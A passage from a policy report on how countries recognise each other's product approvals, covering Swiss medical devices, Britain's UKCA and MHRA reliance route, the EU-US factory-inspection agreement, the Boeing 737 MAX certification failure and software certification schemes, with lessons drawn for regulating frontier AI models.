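Delay was a separate cost. In a survey for Swiss Medtech's *Trade barrier for Swiss medical devices costs time and money*, manufacturers expected to wait a year longer on average for market approval, and up to two years for some products. The association put the expected loss of sales at about CHF 1bn over three years. If the manufacturers earned 30% on those sales, they would lose about CHF 300m in profit, close to the CHF 264m or so that the paperwork would cost over the same period. Both estimates come from an industry that wanted the agreement restored, and they are based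 on firms' expectations rather than their later accounts.

Swiss hospitals and patients also lost suppliers. Switzerland buys up to 54% of its medical devices from the EU, according to MME (2021), a Swiss law firm. After the agreement lapsed, 1,200 fewer companies served the Swiss market, as reported in Citeline's *Getting Back On The EU Agenda Is Uppermost For Swiss Medtech Industry*. This figure doesn't measure how many products disappeared, since some firms may have sold only a few items that others also made.

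Switzerland's import rules added to the burden by requiring foreign manufacturers to name a Swiss representative. In December 2021 officials agreed with the industry to stop requiring the representative's details on the device or its packaging, according to Global Compliance News. The government had already given firms more time to meet the new duties.

Switzerland has also investigated letting private bodies assess devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved, according to Medtech Insight's *Swiss Industry Makes Breakthrough For Local Market Device Labeling*. Accepting American devices would give Swiss hospitals more choice and make them less dependent on the EU, though they would rely on the FDA instead. It would not help Swiss companies sell in Germany, and Citeline reports that the industry's overriding priority is still to work closely with the EU system.

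### Britain's own product mark

Britain came close to imposing a similar burden on itself. After leaving the EU, it created its own product mark, UK Conformity Assessed (UKCA), and planned to stop accepting the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules. Both marks initially had the same rules because Britain had kept EU product law as it stood at the end of 2020. The new mark therefore gave consumers no extra protection at the start, so P and F were close to zero. Exporters would have had to pay twice to show that they met the same requirements.

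The government put off the change until the end of 2024, then legislated to keep accepting the CE mark indefinitely for 21 sets of product rules. To justify this, officials worked out what firms would pay if acceptance ended, using a four-step method set out in the Department for Business and Trade's *Impact Assessment for the Product Safety and Metrology etc. (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024).

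1. About 18,500 British manufacturers made goods covered by the change. Some 52% of them did not yet use UKCA, and about 20% exported to the EU. That left around 2,000 firms that would need double testing.
2. Each firm had an average of six product ranges a year that needed an outside check.
3. For 40% of these ranges the firm would pay for a full assessment, at about £13,300 each. The rest would need only a cheaper recertification at £2,000. The bill came to about £39,200 a year per firm, or £77m for all of them.
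4. Over ten years, with later years discounted, this came to £584m. After adding staff time and relabelling, and subtracting the cost of learning the new rules, officials arrived at a saving of £640.5m.

The estimated saving of £640.5m has a wide range, from £184.7m to £1.66bn. Firms that answered the department's survey gave average costs for a full assessment ranging from £1,500 to £200,000. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which independently scrutinises such estimates, accepted the calculation of the effect on business but rated the wider cost-benefit analysis "Weak" in *The Product Safety and Metrology etc. (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). It also pointed out that the estimate assumes Britain would otherwise have stopped accepting CE marking, and that the saving is about zero compared with the arrangements already in place.

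The £640.5m estimate also leaves out the possibility that overseas suppliers would sell less in Britain, which may have been the larger risk. Some told the department that they would limit their sales there if Britain stopped accepting CE, and goods that need one of the two marks make up about £110bn of British imports a year. In terms of the formula, the department measured D carefully but left out q × A, the possible losses from reduced supply. An official estimate for AI might do the same if it counted only the cost of tests.

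### What recognition does to trade

Many of the barriers that MRAs remove are procedural. A survey of more than 8,000 EU exporters recorded over 2,300 problems with proving that products met foreign rules. According to *How Important are Mutual Recognition Agreements for Trade Facilitation?*, from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, more than 90% of these problems lay at least partly in the procedure rather than in meeting the technical requirement itself.

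Economists usually measure the effect of an agreement on trade with a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from their size and the distance between them. They then check whether countries with an agreement trade more than predicted. Disdier, Stone and van Tongeren (2019) applied this method to regulatory cooperation clauses in trade agreements in *Trade and Economic Effects of IRC*, and noted that there was little existing empirical evidence on the benefits.

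*Your assessment is welcome here* provides the clearest single estimate, finding that Mexico's arrangement on electronics with the United States and Canada raised exports of the covered products by around 23%. That effect is large, but the three countries were already close trading partners with a free trade agreement, so a country with weaker links to its partner should expect less.

The effect on trade also depends on the form of the agreement. Chen and Mattoo (2004) found in *Regionalism in Standards* that both common standards and mutual recognition agreements increased trade between the countries that joined. Common standards reduced the exports of developing countries outside the group, possibly because their firms found it harder to meet stricter rules. Mutual recognition agreements promoted trade more evenly, unless restrictive rules of origin limited the benefit to goods made in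 the member countries. Such rules could exclude a frontier model made in California and sold through a Swiss company, so a recognition treaty between Switzerland and the EU might not cover the models that matter most to both.

Increases in trade raise real income by a smaller proportion. Changes in technical rules between 2012 and 2017 cut world trade by 1.4% but real income by only 0.06%, according to *General equilibrium effects of technical non-tariff measures*, partly because firms sold more at home. The income figure excludes any safety benefits of the rules. All these studies concern goods that a laboratory can test against a written specification, so their results may not carry over to AI models.

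### Rules without a vote

Alignment also has drawbacks, though official estimates seldom quantify them. The most obvious is losing a say in the rules. British companies that sell in the EU already have to follow rules made in Brussels, where Britain no longer has a seat, and a summer 2026 commentary on Mondaq describes the country, for those companies, as "a rule taker not a rule maker". Full alignment would also bind companies that don't sell there, which would be 80% of British manufacturers if, as the Department for Business and Trade assumed, only 20% sell to the EU. In return, those companies would have one set of rules to learn if they later decided to export.

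An aligned country also imports the larger regulator's mistakes. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations was a reasonable guide when more computing in training usually meant a more capable model. Newer reasoning models have complicated that link, as *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* notes, and some recent proposals use a company's AI spending instead. A country with its own law could change the test as soon as its experts lost confidence in it, while an aligned country would have to wait for Brussels to do so. David Frost, Britain's former Brexit negotiator, similarly argues that independence lets a country adjust to circumstances and correct its mistakes. This only helps if the country's officials notice the mistake and have the expertise to write something better.

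Countries that align also have less room to experiment, which matters when nobody yet knows how best to regulate frontier AI. American states have tried a variety of approaches. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the strictest proposals failed to gain support, while more modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. Comparing these approaches could help Congress write a federal law, and there would have been much less to compare if every state had copied the first bill. But CSIS also found that four measures for developers appear repeatedly in American and international rules. A country that copied those four would probably give up little room to experiment.

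Recognition can also erode the skills a country would need to diverge later. In September 2023, Britain had 145 bodies approved to test products for its own mark. The department warned that some might close once firms could use EU bodies instead, and that Britain might also lose experts who help write standards, whose expertise it considered hard to rebuild. The RPC wanted the department to consider whether accepting CE would make it harder or more costly for Britain to diverge later. A government that relied entirely on foreign evaluations of AI models would run the same risk of losing its own testers and their expertise.

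### A moving target

The British legislation of 2024 accepted EU product rules only as they stood at the end of that year. A machine that meets the EU's new machinery regulation, which applies from 2027, may therefore carry a valid CE mark and still break British law. Ministers had no power to follow such changes, or to stop accepting a particular set of EU rules, according to an assessment published by the UK Parliament for a later bill. That bill was meant to give them the power. The estimated saving of £640.5m depended on the assumption that neither side would change its rules for ten years.

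The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In May, the European Parliament and member states provisionally agreed to postpone them, according to ITPro's *‘This closes a gap that has caused real uncertainty in the market’*. The postponement took effect only days before the deadline. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment or policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and toys, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

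A country that had copied the original timetable into its own law would have had to either rush an amendment through its parliament that summer or hold its own companies to duties that their German competitors would not face for another 16 months. Companies that had prepared on time also lost out, because they spent money earlier than competitors that had waited. On the German estimate, a firm with one high-risk system would have spent about $600,000 well before it had to.

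Dynamic alignment would have solved the problem of dates, but an aligned country would also have had to adopt the same regulation's other changes. The regulation banned AI that makes intimate deepfakes of people without their consent, gave relief to companies with up to 750 staff, and weakened a duty on firms to make sure their employees understand AI. The country's government might have welcomed some of these changes and opposed others, but it would have had no vote on them.

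The postponement did not cover the duties on general-purpose models, and the AI Office gained wider powers to inspect premises and demand records. A country that followed only the EU's rules for frontier models would have avoided the change of dates, but its regulator would have needed similar powers over developers whose staff, computers and records are mostly abroad.

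## Why does recognition work for medicines and aircraft, and when has it failed?

New medicines and airliners need a licence before they can be sold or enter service, and the regulator that grants it keeps a detailed file on what it examined. A foreign regulator can therefore find out what it is accepting, which was impossible with the informal American clearance of GPT-5.6. Recognition still took years to build in both fields. It failed when regulators around the world accepted the American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other.

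### Britain's International Recognition Procedure

Since January 2024 the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has offered a faster route for medicines that a trusted foreign regulator has already approved. This is reliance. The MHRA gives "significant weight" to the foreign assessment, in the World Health Organization's words (quoted in *Accelerating Global Access for Indication Extension Through Regulatory Reliance Pilot*), but still issues the licence itself.

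The MHRA's guidance, *International Recognition Procedure* (2025), lists the regulators whose approvals count: the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the national regulators of Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland, the United States, the EU member states, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The procedure replaced one that covered only EU decisions.

A company can use a foreign approval in Britain only if the foreign regulator carried out its own full review. If Singapore had approved a drug by relying on the American review, the company could not use the Singaporean approval. This rule stops a mistake from passing through several regulators who each assumed another had checked. Emergency approvals do not count either, though conditional ones do. The medicine must have the same ingredients in the same amounts and form as the one the foreign regulator approved.

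Applications follow one of two routes.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the foreign approval | Up to 2 years | Up to 10 years, or more in exceptional cases |
| Time limit | 60 days | 110 days |
| Pause for the company's answers | None | One, at day 70, of up to 60 days |
| Medicines covered | Those that meet none of the criteria for Route B | Those that meet any one of 23 criteria |
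| If major objections remain at the deadline | The case may move to Route B | The MHRA seeks advice from an expert commission and moves the case to its national 210-day timetable |

The 23 criteria show where the MHRA is reluctant to rely on another regulator's judgement. Some concern novelty or thin evidence, such as the first drug of its class, a gene therapy, or a main trial with no comparison group. Others concern things the foreign regulator did not examine, such as an extra factory or newer safety data. A third set concerns circumstances in Britain, such as a medicine that needs special safety measures there.

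The company has to send the MHRA every version of the foreign regulator's assessment reports, the regulator's questions and the company's answers, summaries of meetings, the approval letter and a list of differences between the foreign and British applications. In supplementary notes, the MHRA requires the assessment package to be complete, in English and unredacted except for personal details. Britain therefore doesn't need a treaty with the United States or Japan to read their regulators' reasoning, because a company that wants to sell in Britain has every reason to provide it.

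The MHRA then makes what it calls a targeted assessment. It checks that each factory has a current certificate of good manufacturing practice, reviews the plan for managing the medicine's risks, and can reject an application if it finds the evidence too weak. The company must disclose whether any other listed regulator has refused or suspended the medicine. After approval, it must tell the MHRA without delay if the foreign regulator concludes, even provisionally, that the medicine's risks outweigh its benefits. In July 2026 the agency added guidance on the procedure's scope and timetable extensions, according to the update log of the MHRA's *International Recognition Procedure* (2026).

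### Results so far

The MHRA (2024) announced that the first approval, for a new formulation of the bone drug Xgeva, took 30 days. The MHRA (2026) reported that the median decision in September 2026 took 60 days on Route A and 109 on Route B, and that it had met its time limits in 96% of cases since April. Companies mostly use the procedure to change licences they already hold. The consultancy LCP counted 453 approvals of such changes by January 2025.

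The record for new medicines is more mixed. In *A Review of the UK's International Recognition Procedure*, Wang, Zhang and Uddin used a freedom of information request to obtain the MHRA's decisions up to May 2025. They found 25 new active substances. The 14 that went through Route B took 184 days on average, against a limit of 110. Part of the gap is probably because the limit excludes time spent waiting for companies' answers, and some cases may have moved to the national timetable.

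Recognition is also not always quicker. In September 2026 the median new active substance took 86 days on Britain's own national route, less than a typical Route B case. Between April and June the national median was 162 days, according to the MHRA's *Quarter 1 2026-27* (2026). These medians vary so much because they rest on few cases. The MHRA approved only 39 new medicines by all routes in the year to March 2026.

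The official timetable also leaves out the wait for the foreign approval. Because of that wait, the procedure does not necessarily get medicines to patients as quickly as possible, as Tasneem Fatima Keshavji, who heads it at the MHRA, acknowledged in May 2025 (Pink Sheet, *UK's International Recognition Procedure*, 2025). Of the 14 Route B medicines that Wang and colleagues studied, 11 became available in the EU before Britain. The other three, which used American or Canadian approvals, became available in Britain first.

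Those 11 medicines all used EU approvals, although the procedure accepts approvals from seven jurisdictions. Keshavji explained that many British requirements resemble the EU's, while a file written for the American FDA or Health Canada needs extra material. Companies also struggle to obtain unredacted FDA reports, according to *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment*. Britain could widen its list of trusted regulators at once, but its rules and paperwork developed over decades in the EU system and change more slowly.

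Jallow, O'Neill and colleagues found in *The Impact of Brexit on Pharmaceutical Regulation and Approval in the UK* that Britain relied on EU decisions for 63% of the 99 new active substances it approved between 2021 and 2024, and on other foreign regulators for another 10%. British approvals lagged by 7.9 months and EU approvals by 5.3. They concluded that independence had not made approval faster or more autonomous, though reliance had largely kept new medicines available. Only the last of those four years fell under the new procedure, and the lag also depends on when companies choose to apply.

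The MHRA does not want to rely only on foreign reviews. It aims to assess at least half of new innovative therapies through its own national route, according to Citeline's *'At Least Half' Of Novel Drug Filings To Take National Assessment Route*. This would give its assessors the practice they need to spot a weak foreign review.

### The EU–US agreement on factory inspections

The EU and the United States accept each other's inspections of medicine factories, but each still decides for itself whether a medicine is safe and effective. Before they agreed to this, both sometimes inspected the same plant in the same year, even if it had a strong record, according to the FDA.

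The transatlantic mutual recognition agreement of the late 1990s, whose electrical safety annex stalled, also had an annex on medicines. Neither side ever fully implemented the medicines annex, according to the EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026). The two sides began again after a later US law let the FDA recognise foreign inspectorates that it judged capable of meeting American requirements.

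The FDA and EU regulators spent more than five years checking each other. EU countries already audited one another's inspectorates, and from May 2014 FDA staff went along to watch. They started in Sweden, where the auditors came from Britain and Norway, according to RAPS (2017), the website of a society for regulatory professionals. The audits used 78 common indicators, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Statement on Ensuring Patient Safety, Manufacturing Quality through EU Partnership*. By the end, the FDA had observed audits of all 28 national inspectorates. It had also arranged to share confidential reports with each inspectorate and checked each one's conflict-of-interest rules, according to *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex*, an FDA official's account (Abdoo, 2019).

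The EU accepted the FDA as equivalent in June 2017. The FDA approved European countries one at a time, and under the treaty recognition could not start until the FDA had approved at least eight. Recognition began on 1 November 2017. The FDA accepted French inspections from that date but did not accept German ones until June 2019, 20 months later. Slovakia was the last country approved, on 11 July 2019.

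The treaty text, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Decision No 1/2017* (2017), requires the two systems to be comparable enough for an inspection report to show whether a factory has met the rules, but they need not be identical. Accepting a report means relying on its "factual findings", so the FDA can reach a harsher conclusion than a French inspector from the same facts. Either side can reject a report that contains inconsistencies, suspend an inspectorate, or send its own inspectors after giving written notice. Each must keep auditing its own inspectorates and warn the other quickly about defects and recalls.

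Coverage under the EU-US agreement has grown slowly. Veterinary medicines joined in 2023, and the FDA finished assessing the EU's veterinary authorities only on 29 May 2026. The agreement still leaves out human vaccines, medicines made from blood plasma and gene therapies. It only partly covers inspections done before a new medicine's approval, and the two sides paused work on covering them fully, according to *Despite MRA*, a trade-press article. Since October 2025, EU authorities have also been able to rely on FDA inspections of factories in other parts of the world.

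By December 2019, the FDA had deferred 157 inspections in the EU after reading its partners' reports, Abdoo wrote. The FDA later counted 190 partner inspections in fiscal year 2023 and 198 in 2024, according to RAPS, but only 61 in 2025, according to its *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*. The same report lists 1,248 inspections by the FDA itself in 2025. The agency gives no reason for the fall in partner inspections. Its own inspections abroad barely changed, from 540 to 546, so it does not seem to have made extra trips to replace its partners' work. In 2025 it also used a record 69 partner inspections to help decide on pending applications.

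Since July 2019, the EU–US mutual recognition agreement has also spared EU importers from repeating laboratory tests on batches of human medicines made and tested in the United States. Research-based drug companies reported 25% fewer inspections in 2025 than in 2015–2019, according to the *Annual Regulatory GMP/GDP Inspection Survey 2025 Data* (2026) from EFPIA, the industry's European association. The survey covers inspectorates worldwide, so the EU–US agreement can explain only part of that drop. Savings are also limited because some agencies' internal guidance still requires their own staff to visit at least every five years.

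### How an aircraft approval crosses borders

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries accept each other's certificates of airworthiness if the standards behind them meet an international minimum. The authority in the manufacturer's home country leads the checking of a new design. For Boeing that is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and for Airbus it is the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Other authorities build on that work through a process called validation.

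1. The manufacturer applies to its home authority, which fixes the rules that the design must meet. A new version of an old aircraft can keep some older rules for parts that have not changed much.
2. The manufacturer shows that the design complies, through calculations, laboratory tests and test flights. The authority examines some of this evidence and lets authorised engineers at the manufacturer check the rest.
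3. The authority issues a type certificate, which covers every aircraft built to the design.
4. A foreign authority validates the certificate. Under a bilateral agreement, it looks at novel features, at points where its own rules differ and at other items it has picked out. It accepts the home authority's findings on everything else and issues its own certificate.
5. If a defect appears later, the home authority orders a remedy, and foreign authorities normally adopt the order.

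The current agreement between the EU and the United States took effect in 2011. Validation saves a great deal of work, but it depends on the foreign authority choosing the right items to examine. The foreign authority bases that choice largely on what the manufacturer and the home authority have told it about the design.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The MAX was the latest version of the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its larger engines sat further forward and tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically moved the horizontal tail to push the nose back down. Boeing had strong commercial reasons to present the MAX as little different from earlier 737s. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1m per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training, according to the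 final report of the US House transportation committee in September 2020.

Boeing expanded MCAS during development. At first it worked only at high speed, could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees, and needed two signals to activate: a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and a high force on the aircraft. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let a single angle sensor trigger it. It could also activate repeatedly. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds. The House committee found that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to do so and had judged the result catastrophic.

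The US transport department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight test staff knew of the 2016 change to MCAS, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived those training officials about MCAS. The FAA had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

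The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examined the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. It found that the documents Boeing submitted never covered MCAS as one complete function, and that separate groups had received information about it in fragments. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, while the Boeing unit to which it delegated work had about 1,500.

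The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017, and EASA validated it 19 days later after working alongside the FAA during development. EASA and the other validating authorities relied on the FAA's finding that the flight controls met the rules, and the FAA had relied in part on Boeing's own engineers. The certification documents did not identify the MCAS flight-control software as new and critical, so the foreign authorities had little reason to examine it closely. The British medicines procedure guards against a similar weakness by refusing any foreign review that itself relies on another regulator's review.

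On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, led the flight-control software MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to respond but let the MAX keep flying. That winter it estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, also a MAX, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

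China's regulator was the first to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, on 11 March 2019, and Indonesia followed that day. The FAA responded the same day with a notice that the aircraft was still airworthy. Singapore, Australia, Britain and EASA suspended flights on 12 March. Canada did so on 13 March, and the United States followed a few hours later. Regulators in much of the world had accepted the FAA's approval of the aircraft, but for two days they overruled its judgment that the aircraft could keep flying.

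### Europe's second look

EASA set four conditions of its own for letting the MAX fly again. It would approve Boeing's changes itself, without delegating any of that work to the FAA; it would carry out a wider review of the design; investigators had to understand both accidents well enough; and pilots had to be properly trained. The FAA's work focused on MCAS and the systems connected with it. EASA started there too, but went on to review the whole flight control system and how pilots would cope with several warnings at once. Its own pilots flew the modified aircraft in September 2020.

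The reviews partly overlapped. EASA, Canada and Brazil joined the FAA in evaluating the new pilot training, and all accepted Boeing's main repair. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls.

The FAA lifted its ban on the MAX on 18 November 2020, and EASA followed ten weeks later, on 27 January 2021. EASA added a requirement that pilots be allowed to cut power to a false stall warning that shook the control column and distracted them, and it temporarily barred airlines from using the MAX for certain high-precision landings. Boeing also agreed, at EASA's urging, to work on a further source of angle-of-attack data. After the ten-week delay, EASA's decision differed only modestly from the FAA's, but EASA could not have known in advance that it would, and European passengers had reason to want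 a decision that did not depend on the FAA's judgment.

### What recognition needs

Recognition of medicines and aircraft depends on five conditions: a product that stays the same after approval, agreed test methods, long safety records, regulators that audit each other, and a right to reopen a decision. Recognition failed for the 737 MAX even though several of these conditions were met on paper.

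A medicine's recipe and manufacturing process stay fixed unless the company applies to change them, which is much harder to ensure for software in a car or a medical device. The 737 MAX also stayed fixed after approval, in that the MCAS software that failed was the software the FAA had certified. Boeing made the damaging change before approval, after it had first described the software to the FAA. A fixed product helps a foreign regulator only if the file describes the finished version. Britain asks drug companies to list any differences between their foreign and British applications, but such a list would not have exposed a change that the first regulator's own engineers had missed.

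Aviation authorities share test methods more closely than most other regulators do. American and European rules both treat a failure as more serious when pilots have less chance of correcting it. The shared method did not help because the error was in the assumption about how quickly pilots would react. Regulators who use the same method can repeat the same mistake, so a second regulator is most useful when it questions an assumption that the first took for granted.

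The safety record that looked excellent came from older aircraft, and MCAS in its final form had no service history. Boeing had built the 737 for half a century, and no American passenger airline had a fatal crash between February 2009 and April 2018. The MHRA has a better rule, which is to send the first drug of a class down the slower route, however familiar the company or the foreign regulator.

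The clearest difference between medicines and aircraft is in how regulators audited each other. FDA staff observed an audit of every European inspectorate before the agency relied on all of them. The FAA and EASA also had long-standing contacts and checks on each other's systems, but these did not show European officials how little of Boeing's work the FAA was examining. An audit of the FAA's Boeing oversight office that counted staff and followed a few safety assessments from start to finish might have revealed the problem, but it would have been intrusive, and it is far from certain that either side would have agreed to it before the crashes.

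The right to reopen an approval worked, though late. No treaty obliged China or EASA to wait for the FAA before banning the 737 MAX, and their bans probably saved lives if the FAA's own risk estimate was roughly right. But they had the same power after the Lion Air crash, and they let the MAX keep flying for more than four months, still following the FAA's lead. Authorities can also use the right for political ends, as the EU did when it let its recognition of Swiss device makers lapse for reasons unrelated to their products.

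Using that right requires engineers and test pilots. EASA, Canada and Brazil had enough of them to question Boeing directly, while many smaller authorities had to wait for one of the large ones and then follow it. Britain had left EASA less than a month before the European ban ended, but its regulator worked closely with EASA and lifted the British ban on the same day.

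## What changes when the product is software that keeps changing?

A certificate describes the tested version of a product, which is enough for a drug whose formula stays the same for ten years. Software makers release updates every few weeks, and each update can remove a weakness or introduce one. If a certificate lapses with every update, makers have a reason to delay fixes, but if it survives every update, it may end up on a product that no tester has seen.

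Regulators can certify one version of the software and review it again when it changes, audit how the maker produces and releases updates, or agree in advance which changes need no new review. They already use each of these approaches for some kinds of software, and governments accept each other's results in several of these fields.

### Common Criteria: one certificate, one version

Common Criteria is an international standard for testing the security of IT products such as operating systems and firewalls. The maker states what its product protects and against which threats. A licensed laboratory tests those claims, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept each other's certificates without repeating the tests. A member can accept certificates without issuing any, as Cyprus has done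 since joining in August 2025 as a "certificate consuming" participant, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*.

Governments limit how much testing they will accept from each other. Common Criteria grades the depth of testing from EAL1, the lightest, to EAL7. At EAL2 the laboratory studies a basic design and runs its own tests, and at EAL4 it also examines some of the source code. The first version of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), from 2000, covered certificates up to EAL4. Its September 2014 replacement stops at EAL2, plus a set of requirements on repairing flaws, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI. Members accept more than that only where experts have written a shared specification for a class of products. The Common Criteria Management Committee's *Vision Statement*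 justifies this approach on the grounds that recognition should rest on a level everyone can achieve and that testing should not seriously harm prices or delivery dates.

Governments with years of experience of each other's laboratories agreed to reduce how far they rely on them. In September 2026 a Nokia network device gained an EAL3+ certificate under the EU's own Common Criteria scheme, according to *Common Criteria Certificates*, a list from the testing laboratory atsec. The global arrangement obliges countries outside the EU to accept that certificate only up to EAL2. If AI testing goes the same way, governments will accept each other's routine tests of frontier models but repeat the deeper ones themselves, such as tests of whether a model helps with weapons.

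Each certificate also names a version. On one day in February 2026, atsec listed two certificates for two releases of the same Linux system, SUSE Linux Enterprise Server 15. It added one for Apple's macOS 26 on 17 July 2026, about ten months after the system's release and shortly before the autumn, when Apple normally releases the next version.

When a maker changes a certified product, it sends the certification body an analysis of how the change affects security. For a minor change, the body extends the existing certificate. A major change needs a new evaluation, though the laboratory can reuse earlier evidence. Certificates normally expire after five years even if the product has not changed, because attackers learn new methods. The system is slow, so a hospital that installs an urgent security patch on the day it comes out may be running a version that nobody has certified yet, though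 it is probably right to install it.

Some European agencies have tried to shorten the wait for certification by giving testers a fixed amount of time. The *MRA of Cybersecurity Evaluation Certificates issued under a Fixed-time Certification Process*, published by France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, lets participating agencies recognise each other's fixed-time certificates. Only government bodies from the EU and the European Free Trade Association can join, so Switzerland is eligible but Britain is not. A fixed time makes the end date predictable, but testers who run out of time may miss flaws.

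### Cars: auditing the maker as well as the vehicle

Carmakers send software to vehicles long after selling them, and an update can alter features that a regulator has approved, such as steering. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156*, in force since 22 January 2021, sets common rules for these updates. According to *UNECE R156*, by the software company itemis, a manufacturer has to meet requirements for both its own organisation and each type of vehicle.

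1. The manufacturer sets up a software update management system, meaning documented procedures for choosing which vehicles to update, checking the effects, protecting the update from tampering and restoring the old version if installation fails.
2. An approval authority audits the system and issues a certificate. According to SecureWorld, it lasts at most three years, and the authority can check at any time that the manufacturer still complies.
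3. The authority approves the vehicle type, which it cannot do unless the manufacturer has passed the audit.
4. The manufacturer gives each version of the approved software a code. UL Solutions' *Software Update Management Systems* describes a code for steering software that joins the number of the UN steering regulation to the manufacturer's own version number.
5. Before each update, the manufacturer works out whether it affects the approval. If it does, the manufacturer goes back to the authority. Otherwise it releases the update and keeps a record.

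The regulation belongs to a 1958 UN agreement under which countries that apply a given regulation accept each other's approvals. Britain, Switzerland and the EU are parties, but Canada and the United States are not. A country that accepts a foreign vehicle approval therefore also accepts the foreign authority's judgement that the manufacturer can manage changes by itself.

The system is most vulnerable at the fifth step, because the manufacturer is the first to judge whether its own update matters, much as Boeing was with MCAS. Regulation 156 reduces this risk by requiring audits of how the manufacturer decides and records that an inspector can read later, but it cannot guarantee that the engineers will notice what an update does.

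A process certificate can also go out of date when the rules change. UN members prepared an amended series of the regulation that may require manufacturers to change their systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) describes a proposal to make each certificate state which series it covers, and reports that the UN vehicle forum adopted the revised certificate forms by 42 votes to none. A foreign authority needs to know the series because two firms with valid certificates might have passed different audits.

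The evidence that countries have adopted the system is stronger than the evidence that it prevents accidents. Itemis and UL Solutions, which both sell services to manufacturers, describe what an audit requires but don't measure whether audited firms release fewer faulty updates. Still, if a steering update turns out to be dangerous, the manufacturer can use the version codes to identify every vehicle type that has it.

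### Medical AI: approving changes in advance

The FDA lets makers of AI medical devices submit a plan for future changes along with the device. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the plan describes each change, how the maker will test it and what result counts as a pass, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025 (*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025)).

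The FDA recommends that a maker's plan for updating its software include only a few specific changes that the maker can test, and every change must keep the device within its intended use. For example, a maker might retrain its software on more scans of the same kind or adapt it to a new scanner. The plan must state whether updates will be automatic and whether every hospital will get the same ones. The maker will probably need a new application if it makes a significant change outside the plan or if a change fails the agreed tests. Departing from the plan generally makes the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it.

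Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a scarring lung disease from chest scans, is an example of this method. The first version used only the scan. The maker added a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and kept the old version for patients without those measurements. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same 300 patients. Of the 83 who had the disease, the old version identified 34 and the new one 37. Among the other 217, false alarms fell from 29 to 26.

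These gains are too small to show that the new version is better. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues set out to show only that it was not worse by more than ten percentage points, and the new version passed. Some of the researchers work for the maker. The useful part of the design is that it compares the new version with the one the FDA had authorised. If a maker compared each update only with the one before it, five small declines could each pass and add up to a large one. Under American law, a competitor seeking clearance because its device is equivalent to an existing one must likewise compare it with the version the FDA authorised, before any changes under the plan.

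Few manufacturers have used change plans so far. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found change plans in 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, about 17%. They suggest that manufacturers are unsure how to use the plans, and the FDA finished its guidance only in December 2024. The median review took 162 days, so a manufacturer that avoids one new application saves several months.

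Authorisation of a change plan in one country does not yet carry over easily to others. The FDA, Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator published shared principles for machine learning in medical devices in 2021, but these do not oblige Canada or Britain to accept a plan that the FDA has authorised.

Frontier models would also fit this system badly because they have no single intended use. Software that reads lung scans has one job, and its maker can say before retraining what a better result would look like. The developer of a general-purpose model can't list in advance what the next model will be able to do, and governments most want to know about those new abilities.

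### Security labels for connected devices

In 2016 attackers took over home routers and cameras and used them to cut off much of the internet on the US East Coast, according to *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*, from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA). The main victims were people other than the cameras' owners. CSA responded to such risks with a voluntary four-level label for connected consumer devices.

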